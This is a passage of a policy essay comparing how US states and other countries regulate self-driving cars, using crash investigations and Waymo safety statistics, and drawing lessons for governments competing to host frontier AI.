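Arizona law and Uber's own policy already forbade the operator to watch a video while driving. It is hard to compare Arizona with neighbouring California, because Uber also held a California permit on the day of the crash. California's conditions included special training for operators and earlier testing off public roads, and Uber had satisfied the state that it met them. The conditions that the NTSB describes did not require a second person in the car or a working emergency brake of the kind Uber had switched off. Pennsylvania, where Uber also tested, had no guidance on testing before the crash.

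Much the same thing could have happened if Uber had stayed in San Francisco, but the lack of oversight in Arizona still mattered somewhat. Uber filed nothing with the state before or during its tests, because its cars always had somebody inside. No official therefore had occasion to ask how one person, who had already driven the same loop of road 73 times, would stay alert night after night. An application that asked for a plan to deal with inattention might have led Uber to write one, and a competent reviewer might have noticed that Uber had both removed the second operator and disabled the Volvo's automatic emergency braking. The NTSB recommended that every state require and review such applications, while admitting that nobody had properly studied whether state rules made testing safer.

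Ducey suspended Uber's tests on 26 March. Uber's California permit was due to expire five days later, and the company told reporters that it would not reapply, according to KQED. California's DMV told the company that any new application would have to address the investigations into the crash. Arizona made no other changes, and the NTSB noted twenty months later that other companies could still test there as Uber had. It recommended an application process with a panel of experts to review the plans. In 2021 Arizona's legislature instead wrote the governor's framework into law.

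Pennsylvania learned the most from the Tempe crash. State officials told the NTSB that it had strongly influenced the guidance they published in July 2018. The guidance asks companies for a plan to counter fatigue and inattention and, for testing above 25 mph, either a second person in the front of the car or extra training for a lone operator. The scheme was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state had joined by 2019 because they valued official approval. Each had to send more documents or explanations before it was accepted. When Uber resumed testing, it did so in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in each car.

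### How California stopped Cruise

California's permits didn't keep dangerous cars off the road either. In August 2023 a state commission let Cruise, General Motors' self-driving taxi company, charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at all hours, although the city objected that the cars blocked fire engines. On 2 October a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which braked but hit her too. The taxi then tried to pull over, as a minimal risk manoeuvre often requires, and dragged her about 6 m.

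The DMV said that Cruise had at first shown it only the part of the video before the dragging, but Cruise disputed this. On 24 October the department immediately suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying that the cars were unsafe for the public and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety.

Cruise was also running driverless cars in Arizona and Texas. Neither state ordered it to stop, but two days later the company took its driverless cars off the road everywhere, and in November it recalled 950 of them to correct the software. Strict regulation in one state had in effect protected pedestrians in Phoenix and Austin too. In 2024 Cruise started again with people at the wheel, first in Phoenix, then in Dallas and Houston, and only later in the San Francisco area, on a small scale. General Motors closed the taxi business that December.

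California's ability to demand evidence and act on it within weeks was effective. Its earlier review had approved Cruise, as it had approved Uber in 2017.

### Texas adds an authorisation

Texas was initially more permissive than Arizona. Its 2017 law let driverless cars operate if they could obey traffic law and had a recording device, registration and insurance, and it barred state agencies and cities from regulating them further. According to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), Senate Bill 2807 removed the ban on regulation by state agencies, although they still may not discriminate against automated vehicles. A company that carries passengers or goods without a human driver now needs authorisation from the Texas DMV. Operating without it is a crime, and each day is a separate offence.

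Texas's authorisation is easy to get. It costs nothing and never expires, according to the Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. The company acknowledges in writing that its vehicles meet six requirements, such as being able to reach a safe stop after a failure, and certifies that it has given the state police a plan for firefighters and ambulance crews. The department must approve any complete application. It doesn't test the vehicle or ask for a safety case.

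Taking an authorisation away is slower. The department must send the company a notice with its evidence and give it a reasonable time to fix the problem. If the company fails to do so, the department issues a decision, and a request for review can delay its effect by up to 20 days. The department can use this procedure only if the operation has caused serious bodily injury or is likely to, so it does not cover a taxi that merely annoys neighbours and may not cover one that blocks an ambulance. The department may, however, suspend a company immediately for failing to update its paperwork.

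An injury like the one in the Cruise case would have met the Texas threshold, but the company could have kept its authorisation by certifying in time that it had corrected the software. The Texas rule would not have covered Uber's car in Tempe, because it applies only when there is no human driver.

Even so, Texas added duties while companies were arriving, which a simple race to the bottom wouldn't predict. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) links the tighter rules to robotaxis that had blocked emergency crews. The bill's official statement of purpose doesn't explain legislators' motives, because it covers only the employment status of truck drivers. Public opinion probably made the change easier. A poll reported by Ardary (2026), in *Poll*, found that Texans like the idea of self-driving vehicles but want stronger safety standards and more accountability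 for the companies.

Enforcement began on 28 May 2026, together with a public complaints page that Texas DMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026) announced a few days later. Tesla still launched taxis without steering wheels in Austin in September, although Associated Press' *Tesla launches steering-wheel-free Cybercabs in Austin* (2026) could not establish how soon a real service would follow.

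### Mercedes' Level 3 system in Nevada and California

Mercedes-Benz could not use its German approval for Drive Pilot in the United States. It certified the cars under the same federal standards as any other car, and then only had to comply with state law.

Nevada was the first state to accept Mercedes's system, in January 2023. Under Nevada law, the manufacturer declares that the car meets the state's requirements, including a data recorder and a way for the driver to take over, and the state acknowledges the declaration. California issued a permit for public use in June 2023. The DMV restricted the system to certain motorways in daylight, at up to 40 mph (64 km/h), and excluded city streets, roadworks and heavy rain. These limits are close to those Mercedes had designed for in Germany, so the permit mostly made the system's operational design domain a legal condition.

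California's heavier procedure took Mercedes about five months longer than Nevada's. Mercedes chose to launch in those two states even though Texas and Arizona would have required less. California has many buyers of expensive cars, and a company that sells to the public can't ignore them.

### The argument over the Arizona approach

The Goldwater Institute, a free-market think tank in Phoenix, defends Arizona's approach in *How Arizona Is Driving the Future with Driverless Cars* (2025). Cars must meet federal safety standards, carry insurance and obey traffic law, and the transport department intervenes only when necessary. Companies deal with one state framework rather than a different permit in every city. The institute calls the principle "permissionless innovation" and credits it with a driverless taxi service that had covered over 20 million miles in the state by September 2024 with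 fewer crashes than human drivers. It adds that delay also harms people, including old and disabled people who miss medical appointments because they lack transport.

The timing supports part of this. Waymo's public driverless service in Phoenix began almost three years before California let the company charge for driverless rides around the clock in San Francisco. Phoenix's wide, dry streets must also have helped. But Waymo's safety record is weak evidence for Arizona's law, because Waymo runs the same kind of service under California's permits, and a careful company will be careful under either system. Uber's case shows how Arizona's system works when a company is careless.

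The claim that permits drive away investment is also doubtful. California requires permits, and by January 2019 it had approved 62 for testing with a person in the car. *State Regulation Fosters Autonomous Vehicle Development*, in The Regulatory Review, reports that William Peduto, then mayor of Pittsburgh, thought companies wanted clear rules and officials who understood the technology.

Critics object mostly to the lack of oversight. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* faulted Arizona as well as Uber and the operator. City transport officials, in NACTO's *NTSB Finds Inadequate Safeguards in Place for Self-Driving Vehicle Testing Across U.S*, welcomed the NTSB's attention to systemic causes, which an inquiry limited to the operator and her phone would have missed. *The Regulatory Review* complains that even the stricter states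 collect too little information to judge safety, since California's crash reports gave little more than the number of vehicles involved and whether the car was moving. The NTSB worried that a company wanting to report fewer interventions each year could make its system slower to hand over control, which may be more dangerous.

Research on how policies spread between states gives some support to both camps. Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues, in *The Future of AI Is in the States*, review studies in which states learn from each other's experiments and also compete for residents, firms and tax revenue. Legislators who want a new policy often point to a neighbouring state, usually because they fear losing people and business to it. Firms can exploit this by settling where the rules suit them and then pressing other states to follow, which may lower or raise standards. Complying with different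 rules in every state also costs money, so the same firms may lobby for one national rule.

Learning from self-driving cars was slow and uneven, and much of it depended on one crash that a federal agency investigated thoroughly. The argument has now reopened over trucks. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports public wariness and lawsuits as driverless trucks move from testing into regular use.

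### Federal rules and the race with China

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system or a Level 2 system had been on shortly before the impact. The order gave the federal government crash data that most states had never required. NHTSA has enforced it, and in 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million for omitting from its reports that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian.

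In April 2025 the transport secretary, Sean Duffy, announced a new federal framework for automated vehicles. Its three principles were the safety of vehicles already on the road, the removal of unnecessary regulation, and commercial deployment. Duffy cited competition with China as the reason for it. At the same time, the department eased its crash-reporting order, giving companies five days instead of one to report a serious crash and no longer requiring reports of some minor crashes involving driver assistance. It also opened an exemption programme, previously limited to imported vehicles, to vehicles built in America.

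Here a government relaxed a safety duty while citing competition from China. The change was modest, and five days is still quick. But competition from China doesn't explain why this change would help. China checks vehicles before sale, so American companies aren't losing to a competitor with lighter rules.

In 2019, the NTSB asked the federal government to require companies to submit a safety assessment before testing, and to have NHTSA evaluate it. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* still describes the voluntary reports as having very limited benefit, because nobody evaluates them and many contain little of substance.

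A bill now before Congress would adopt about half of that recommendation. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, introduced by the Republican Bob Latta in February, would require a safety case for each version of an automated driving system before the maker sells or imports it. PolicyRisk's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* adds that the bill would create a national repository of crash data and give the transport secretary until 30 September 2027 to write the detailed rule on safety cases.

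Under a bill proposed in Congress, a state could no longer prohibit the sale of an automated vehicle "if the manufacturer develops a safety case", according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. That wording requires the manufacturer to develop a safety case but doesn't require anyone to find it convincing. UN Regulation No. 185, by contrast, requires an authority to assess the case before sale.

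Latta argues that the country needs national safety standards and has none (Briceno, 2026, *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*). A federal minimum would stop states from undercutting each other, but Congress could set one without stopping states from requiring more. The bill lost its support among Democrats because it would stop them. A House subcommittee advanced the bill on 10 February by 12 votes to 11, on party lines, according to Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills*. Debbie Dingell, the Democrat who had co-sponsored it, withdrew her name and voted against it, though she said she still expected the parties to agree in the end (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). In January, the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, had told the subcommittee that it had "grave concerns" about so broad a claim of federal authority (Brooks, 2026).

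In August 2026, PolicySoup's bill-tracking page *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* still showed the bill in committee. The bill's effect would depend on whether courts read the clause as covering only sales or also the conditions a state sets for using its roads. On the broader reading, California could lose the power to require the kind of permit it suspended to stop Cruise, and NHTSA would have to rely on its crash reports and recalls to identify and stop a similar company.

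## What crash records and sales show about safety

Arizona required less of Uber than California did, and Texas still checks less than California does, but this doesn't show whether more people were harmed as a result. "Lower standards" can mean weaker written requirements, weaker checking, or more harm on the road, and any of these can occur without the others. For example, a careful company may run safe cars under a lax law. A strict law also does little for safety if nobody sells the cars it covers. Harm matters most but is the hardest to measure, because there are few deaths per mile and still few self-driving cars.

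### How far a car must drive to prove itself

Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on their roads in 2013, about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, calculated how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive to show that their death rate is no higher.

Suppose a system causes deaths at a rate of *r* per mile, each independent of the others. The chance that it drives *n* miles without a death is e^(−*rn*). If that chance is only 5%, a clean record over *n* miles is good evidence that the true rate is below *r*, which is what 95% confidence means here. Setting

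e^(−*rn*) = 0.05 gives *n* = 3.0/*r*.

Self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to establish, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

If one person dies during that driving, the distance rises to about 435 million miles. Showing that a system is better than human drivers takes far more miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) gives RAND's estimate as 5 billion miles for a 20% improvement, but objects that such estimates rely on a statistical distribution that is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The developer will also have changed the software many times over that distance, so the early miles are weak evidence of how safe the current version is.

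Researchers therefore count more common events, such as injuries, airbag deployments and crashes reported to the police. They can measure the rates of these events within tens of millions of miles, but the results don't show how often rarer, more serious events happen. A system could be excellent at avoiding minor crashes and still have a rare, terrible fault, like the one that made a Cruise taxi pull over with a woman underneath it.

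### The few Level 3 cars that reached customers

Three carmakers put Level 3 systems into customers' hands in Germany, Japan and the United States, and all three have since given them up.

| | Honda Legend | Mercedes S-Class and EQS | BMW 7 Series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where and when | Japan, from March 2021 | Germany, from 2022; California and Nevada, from late 2023 | Germany, from spring 2024 |
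| Top speed with the system driving | About 50 km/h | 60 km/h, later 95 km/h in Germany; 64 km/h in the United States | 60 km/h |
| Cars with the system | 100 | No public count | No public count |
| What happened to it | Honda stopped making the Legend by early 2022 | Mercedes left it out of the 2026 S-Class | BMW left it out of the 7 Series from April 2026 |

Honda planned only 100 cars from the start. Mercedes and BMW don't seem to have published how many customers bought the option, but the numbers can't be large. Consumer Reports, an American magazine, put a year's sales of the Mercedes S-Class at about 6,500, and only some of those buyers could have wanted a system that worked in just two states. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, calls Level 3 vehicles "very rare" in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*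 (2026).

The manufacturers withdrew their systems for commercial reasons. BMW charged €5,110 for a system that didn't work in rain, in roadworks or below 3°C, according to BMWBlog. In March 2026 its head of development said demand was too low to make Level 3 profitable (S&P Global, 2026). Mercedes had reached much the same conclusion a few weeks earlier. *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (electrive, 2026) reports that both companies saw too few uses for such expensive technology. Stellantis, the group that owns Peugeot and Jeep, had shelved its system in 2025. None of the three systems seems to be on sale in December 2026, though Mercedes has told WardsAuto that it is working on a successor for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h).

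Makers limited their systems more tightly than the law required. The UN rule has allowed speeds up to 130 km/h since January 2023, but the fastest system sold stopped at 95 km/h. The rule may still have raised the price, because it requires systems that operate above 60 km/h to be able to change lanes to reach a safer place.

Instead of Level 3 systems, Mercedes and BMW now offer more capable driver assistance (Level 2), which leaves the driver responsible at all times. IIHS warns that people's attention fades because supervising such a system is monotonous, and that many trust it too much. If the duties attached to Level 3 helped push makers towards Level 2, a strict rule may have been worse for safety than its text suggests. This is speculative, since cost and weak demand alone could explain the change.

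### What so small a fleet can prove

There is no publicly known serious crash in which any of the three systems was in control. One in the United States would probably have become public, because the federal reporting order covers Levels 3 to 5 (Espeland, 2026, *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*). In Germany, a manufacturer must report a serious incident to the authority but need not tell the public.

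Even a perfect record would be very weak evidence of safety. On the generous assumption that 10,000 cars each drive themselves for 1,000 km a year, they would cover about 6.2 million miles a year and take 44 years to reach 275 million miles. Honda's 100 cars would need 4,400 years. Both would really take longer, because slow motorway traffic has a lower death rate than the average road, and more miles are needed to show that the cars match a lower rate.

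The fleet could have exposed a gross defect. But even if those 100 Hondas drove themselves for 100,000 km in total without a crash, the same formula would only put their crash rate below one per 33,000 km, with 95% confidence. Ordinary drivers go many times further than that between crashes. So the Level 3 record can't show whether Germany's or Japan's law was safe.

### Taking back the wheel

The special danger of Level 3 arises when a person who has been watching a film has to start driving again. Because so few Level 3 cars are on the road, most of the evidence about this comes from driving simulators.

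*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) pooled 129 studies and found that people took an average of 2.7 seconds to resume control. Averages for different experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. People were quicker when the situation was urgent and slower when they were holding a phone or tablet.

Many of those experiments staged an emergency, which makes people hurry. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) instead had 26 people drive on a simulated motorway at 70 mph and asked them to take over when nothing was wrong, either while they were just watching or while they were reading a magazine. Half took over within about 4.6 seconds when watching and about 6.1 seconds when reading. But the slowest person in each condition took more than 20 seconds, twice the minimum that the UN rule gives a driver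 before the car may begin to stop.

Drivers may also drive poorly after they put their hands back on the wheel. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues tracked drivers' eyes and steering in a simulator and found that they took around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their control of the car. In *"Take over!"* (2013), Gold and colleagues gave people either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those given five seconds reacted sooner but drove worse.

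People in simulators know that they are being tested and that nothing can hurt them. A commuter who has sat through two hundred uneventful traffic jams may well be slower to respond. The results still suggest that a ten-second warning is enough for most people, but not all, to take hold of the wheel, and that some who do will drive badly for a while afterwards. It is therefore sensible that the UN rule requires the car to handle emergencies itself and to stop safely if nobody responds. Takeover experiments cannot show whether the cars on sale did this reliably, because they test drivers rather than cars.

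### Waymo against human drivers

At least one company's driverless taxis have gone far enough for statistics to be useful. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. That is nearly the distance in RAND's calculation, but the calculation requires that nobody dies. In January 2025 a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the other cars. Waymo was hardly to blame, but the death still counts in the comparison because the human death rate includes such deaths too.

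*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from IIHS, is the best outside study so far. It started with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates, incidents off public roads and events that weren't really crashes left 736. Many were still trivial, because companies had to report scrapes that no ordinary driver would mention. The researchers therefore read each account and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police, disregarding the expensive sensors and the company's fame. Only 22% of the incidents met this standard, even counting the doubtful ones.

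Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding motorways, had 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of its rate to the human rate was 0.25 to 0.40, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Judging which crashes a reasonable person would report is subjective, but police involvement provides a useful check. Police were involved in 16% of the crashes that were excluded and 68% of those confidently included. If anything, the count of Waymo crashes is probably too high.

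The study provides much less evidence about the worst outcomes. It found no fatal Waymo crashes, but human drivers would have only about 1.1 over 50 million miles in those areas, so a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have none about a third of the time. Three of Waymo's crashes involved a cyclist, slightly more than the human rate predicts. With so few crashes, the interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69 times that rate, which is too wide to show whether cyclists are safer or less safe around Waymo's cars.

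Waymo's own figures cover over five times the distance. The company reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death, which implies about three of these more serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. It also reports nine injury crashes with cyclists, against an expected 65, which is much more reassuring than the three crashes in the IIHS study.

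Insurance claims provide a measure of safety that doesn't depend on police reports. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles and found that Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with drivers of the latest cars, which have automatic braking and similar aids, the reductions were still 86% and 90%.

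Waymo contributed to all of this evidence. Its employees wrote the papers its website relies on and helped write the Swiss Re study. IIHS is independent, but its mileage figures came from Waymo, and two of its study's three authors had earlier drawn up a checklist for such studies with Waymo staff. Waymo publishes the identification number of every crash it counts, so outsiders can compare its list with the federal records, but they cannot check the mileage in the same way.

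### What critics say about the comparison

The most common objection is that the average driver is a poor standard. Streetsblog (2026), a site that campaigns for safer streets, called the human bar "way too low". Teoh and colleagues accept that human crash rates include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and that beating those rates does not make a fleet safe. The UN rules and the British act instead use a competent, careful driver as the standard. Such drivers' crash rate is unknown because nobody knows how many miles they drive. But to match Waymo on the IIHS figures, they would have to crash less than a third as often as average drivers.

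Another problem is that many driverless taxis are empty when they crash, so there are fewer people to hurt. Jang (2026) found in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that 28% of the more serious driverless crashes injured somebody, compared with 66% of similar crashes by human drivers. Counting only taxis with passengers raised the driverless figure to 44%, closing about 42% of the gap. An empty car that hurts nobody is still a benefit, unless the empty trips add traffic.

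Jang's method also gives some evidence about companies that publish no mileage, because it compares the mix of crashes rather than how often cars crash. In a rear-end crash between two human drivers, one strikes and the other is struck, so over many crashes the numbers are equal. Driverless cars struck another vehicle from behind only about once for every eight times they were struck. The ratio was similar when Waymo was excluded, but that left so few crashes that the true figure could be anywhere from zero to nearly one in two.

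The companies write the crash accounts, which can affect the results. Jang had a language model read them and compared its answers with the recorded points of contact. In 26 crashes the contact points showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model's answers matched in only seven. The IIHS study also used these accounts to determine who had hit whom. Its finding that Waymos run into the car ahead 91% less often than people do is based on just two crashes, so a couple of misreadings would change it a good deal.

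Crash statistics miss some safety problems. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that safety advocates consider the data incomplete and that blocked ambulances rarely appear in it. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a freeway crash in which somebody tried to drive around a Waymo and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell onto the road below. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, and only crashes in which something touched the Waymo. Those limits match the police data, but they would also exclude crashes that a Waymo caused by driving oddly, if nothing touched it.

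### The same company in lax and strict states

Waymo runs much the same service in Arizona, where it must submit a written statement, and in California, where it needs permits. If laxer laws led to more crashes, Phoenix might have a higher crash rate than San Francisco. The table shows crashes per million miles. The figures for crashes that a person would report to the police come from Teoh and colleagues and cover 2021 to 2024. The injury crash figures come from Waymo and run through June 2026.

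| City | Police-reportable crashes: Waymo, humans | Difference | Injury crashes: Waymo, humans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, Arizona | 1.10, 4.63 | −76% | 0.56, 1.95 | −71% |
| Austin, Texas | 3.60, 3.48 | +3% | 0.52, 3.25 | −84% |
| San Francisco, California | 1.56, 2.40 | −35% | 0.67, 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles, California | 1.16, 4.01 | −71% | 0.86, 2.49 | −65% |

The police-reportable crashes don't separate Arizona from California. Waymo had 31 of them in each state, over 28.2 million miles in Arizona and 21.2 million in California. Its Arizona rate was about three-quarters of its California rate, with a rough 95% interval from 0.46 to 1.24, so the true rates could easily be equal. (The figure for Austin comes from two crashes and is worth ignoring.)

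Of the three larger fleets in the IIHS study, San Francisco's shows the smallest improvement over human drivers, but in Waymo's figures it shows the largest. Law can't explain the discrepancy, because both sources cover the same city under the same permits. The way human crashes are counted seems to explain much of it. In the IIHS data, 53% of human crashes in San Francisco involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix, probably because fewer minor crashes in San Francisco reach the police records. This makes human drivers there look better than they are. Arizona's threshold for reporting damage was also only $300, against $1,000 in California, which makes human drivers in Phoenix look worse by comparison. For injury crashes alone, the IIHS results are similar across the three cities, with Waymo 76% to 81% below human drivers.

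Waymo's injury rate for human drivers in San Francisco is five times the one IIHS used. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported injuries, which accounts for a factor of about 1.5. It also covers only the city and gives most weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, while IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's choice is probably closer to the conditions its taxis face, but either is defensible. The choice changes the result more than any plausible effect of state law would.

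Waymo had slightly lower injury rates in the two permissive states. Their laws don't deserve the credit, because human drivers also hurt fewer people in Phoenix.

A careless company working in both kinds of state would be a better test, but the numbers don't exist. Cruise had 41 police-reportable driverless crashes, 32 of them in San Francisco, but it mostly drove there and didn't publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. The federal government still doesn't require companies to report mileage. Teoh and colleagues want it to require mileage by month and place, which would let anyone compare states properly for every company.

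### Lawsuits, recalls and reputation

Companies have reasons to be careful besides state rules. A company that causes a crash can expect a lawsuit whether the crash happens in Phoenix or San Francisco, and its insurer will consider every claim when setting the next premium. A federal recall applies in every state. Waymo issued one in December 2025 after its taxis drove past stopped school buses, though Hawkins reports that incidents continued afterwards.

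Damage to its reputation can hurt a company more than a fine. Teoh and colleagues observe that two notorious crashes were enough to shut down the programmes of Uber and Cruise. A company that hopes to carry passengers in twenty cities has good reason to avoid a similar crash, whatever the law requires in any one of them. Waymo says it prepares a safety case before it releases a new version of its system, though neither Arizona nor Texas requires it to.

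These pressures cross state lines, so they probably reduce the difference that state laws make. But most of them work only after somebody has been hurt, and only if the facts come out. In Cruise's case, that took a regulator who insisted on seeing the whole video. A company short of money may also care more about surviving the next year than about a lawsuit that might never come. Uber faced the same courts and newspapers as other companies in 2017, and it still took the second person out of its test cars.

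## What the record suggests for countries competing to host frontier AI

A country can host frontier AI by housing data centres, by being home to the companies that develop the models, or by being the first to allow a particular use, such as letting an AI system renew prescriptions without a doctor. Each kind of competition puts pressure on different rules, although politicians often talk about them as a single race.

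Companies choose sites for data centres mainly for cheap electricity, land and quick planning permission. A data centre in Norway can serve customers in Brazil, so rules about what a model may do have little effect on where companies build. Competition for data centres is more likely to weaken planning and environmental rules than rules about models, and most of the harm falls on people who live nearby.

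Being the first country to allow a particular use of AI, such as renewing prescriptions, is the closest match to Germany's 2017 law on Level 3 cars. If the system renews the wrong prescription, the patient probably lives in that country, so its government has the usual reasons to be careful.

Where developers are based matters most for safety, because their home government has the best chance of examining a model before anyone uses it. A government that fears losing its developers may choose to examine their models less closely. The car record is mildly reassuring, because Waymo opened its first public driverless service in Arizona but kept its headquarters in California, which demanded more than Nevada, Arizona or Texas.

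Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, in three anonymous rounds that let them read each other's reasons and revise their answers. Competition between developers or states tied for the highest average severity among 24 risks, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts put the chance that it would lead to a catastrophe by late 2030 at 16.6% if nobody took new precautions. That figure needs some caution, because a catastrophe could mean events as different as a million deaths and a financial loss of $100 billion, and because the experts gave all 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing one even with reasonable precautions.

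### How governments compete and hold back

Most of the leading developers are based in the United States. In May 2026 the White House invited technology executives to watch the president sign an order on early government access to the strongest models. It cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand, after phone calls from David Sacks, its former AI adviser, and other technology leaders, according to Lawfare. The loudest public objection was that the order would slow American developers in the race with China. On 2 June the president signed a version that cut the pre-release government review from 90 days to 30, which *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* describes as the only major change.

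A government shortened a safety review after companies had warned about a rival, which is the closest AI has come to the race that critics fear. But the rival, China, didn't have lighter rules. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank that opposes vetting models before release, points out that the Chinese government can veto the AI products its citizens use.

The June order also disclaimed mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department placed Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models under export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called this a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone, presumably because it couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign. They returned on 1 July, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions*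 (2026).

OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argues that what had happened to Anthropic made it hard for OpenAI to refuse. In early August, the administration finished its "voluntary framework" for reviewing models but did not publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the campaign group Protect Democracy to obtain information about the framework.

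The US administration had promised to leave AI companies alone, but it was now deciding when they could release their products. It may have feared harm at home more than it feared China, since the process began in April, when Anthropic announced how good its Mythos model was at hacking. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests a different motive, the administration's long feud with Anthropic over military uses of the company's models. It is hard to choose between these explanations because the process is secret, whereas a car company refused approval under a UN Regulation can read the requirement it failed to meet.

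Six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have also signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each has promised to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by the end of January. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. The voluntary safety reports that NHTSA invited from self-driving companies had little effect because nobody evaluated them. An auditor could fix that problem if the company gives it enough access and somebody outside the company sees the results.

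*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in Congress that would replace these improvised arrangements. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, much as type approval does for cars. Independent organisations would do the testing.
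- The revised FRONTIER Act would also rely on independent organisations, but it sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies, hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

None of the three would override stronger state laws. In this respect they are more cautious than the SELF DRIVE Act, which would stop states from banning the sale of cars that have a safety case.

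Governments elsewhere have mostly chosen to wait. In July 2026 the European Union postponed its AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, some until December 2027 and others until August 2028, according to The National Law Review. Systems count as high-risk mainly because of how they are used, such as to screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan. Separate duties for the makers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The European Commission had argued that the technical standards for high-risk systems weren't ready, which is a real difficulty, and that simpler rules would help European companies compete.

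Japan's AI law of 2025 has no penalties. The government can investigate harmful cases and give guidance, and companies are supposed to cooperate. Officials say they want Japan to be the most AI-friendly country in the world. The law is much lighter than Japan's approach to self-driving cars, for which the transport ministry wrote a binding standard before it approved Honda's Legend.

Britain wants an international agreement first. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out Andy Burnham's plan to use the country's G20 presidency in 2027 to agree a "Manchester Compact". Its four aims are that

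- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Few governments would object to any of these, so they are easy to sign. That leaves the difficult part to the standards that Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish for discussion. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that dedicated British legislation will have to wait, although Parliament is pressing for stronger oversight.

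*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says international meetings had already drifted away from safety towards investment and national sovereignty. But it also finds signs of agreement on one requirement, that developers write and publish a safety framework. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Governments that compete can also copy each other's safeguards, as with Nevada's and California's early rules for self-driving cars.

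### What held car standards up, and whether AI has it

Self-driving cars had several protections against a race to the bottom, though no country had all of them. Frontier AI has some of these protections, and governments could build others.

| Protection | Self-driving cars | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale | Required in Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and China, but not by American federal law | Exists in China, and informally in the United States; the MONITOR Act would make it law there |
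| Mutual recognition | Under the 1958 Agreement | Doesn't exist; could be built |
| Exporters' need for foreign markets | Strong for carmakers | Exists for models sold abroad; no counterpart for models that a company keeps for its own use |
| Agreed tests | Some fixed tests in Regulation No. 157; mostly a safety case in No. 185 | No agreed pass mark; could be built |
| Harm falls where permission was given | Almost always | True of some uses; no counterpart for cyberattacks or weapons |
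| Power to recall | Yes | Exists for models that run on the company's own computers; no counterpart once anyone can download the model |

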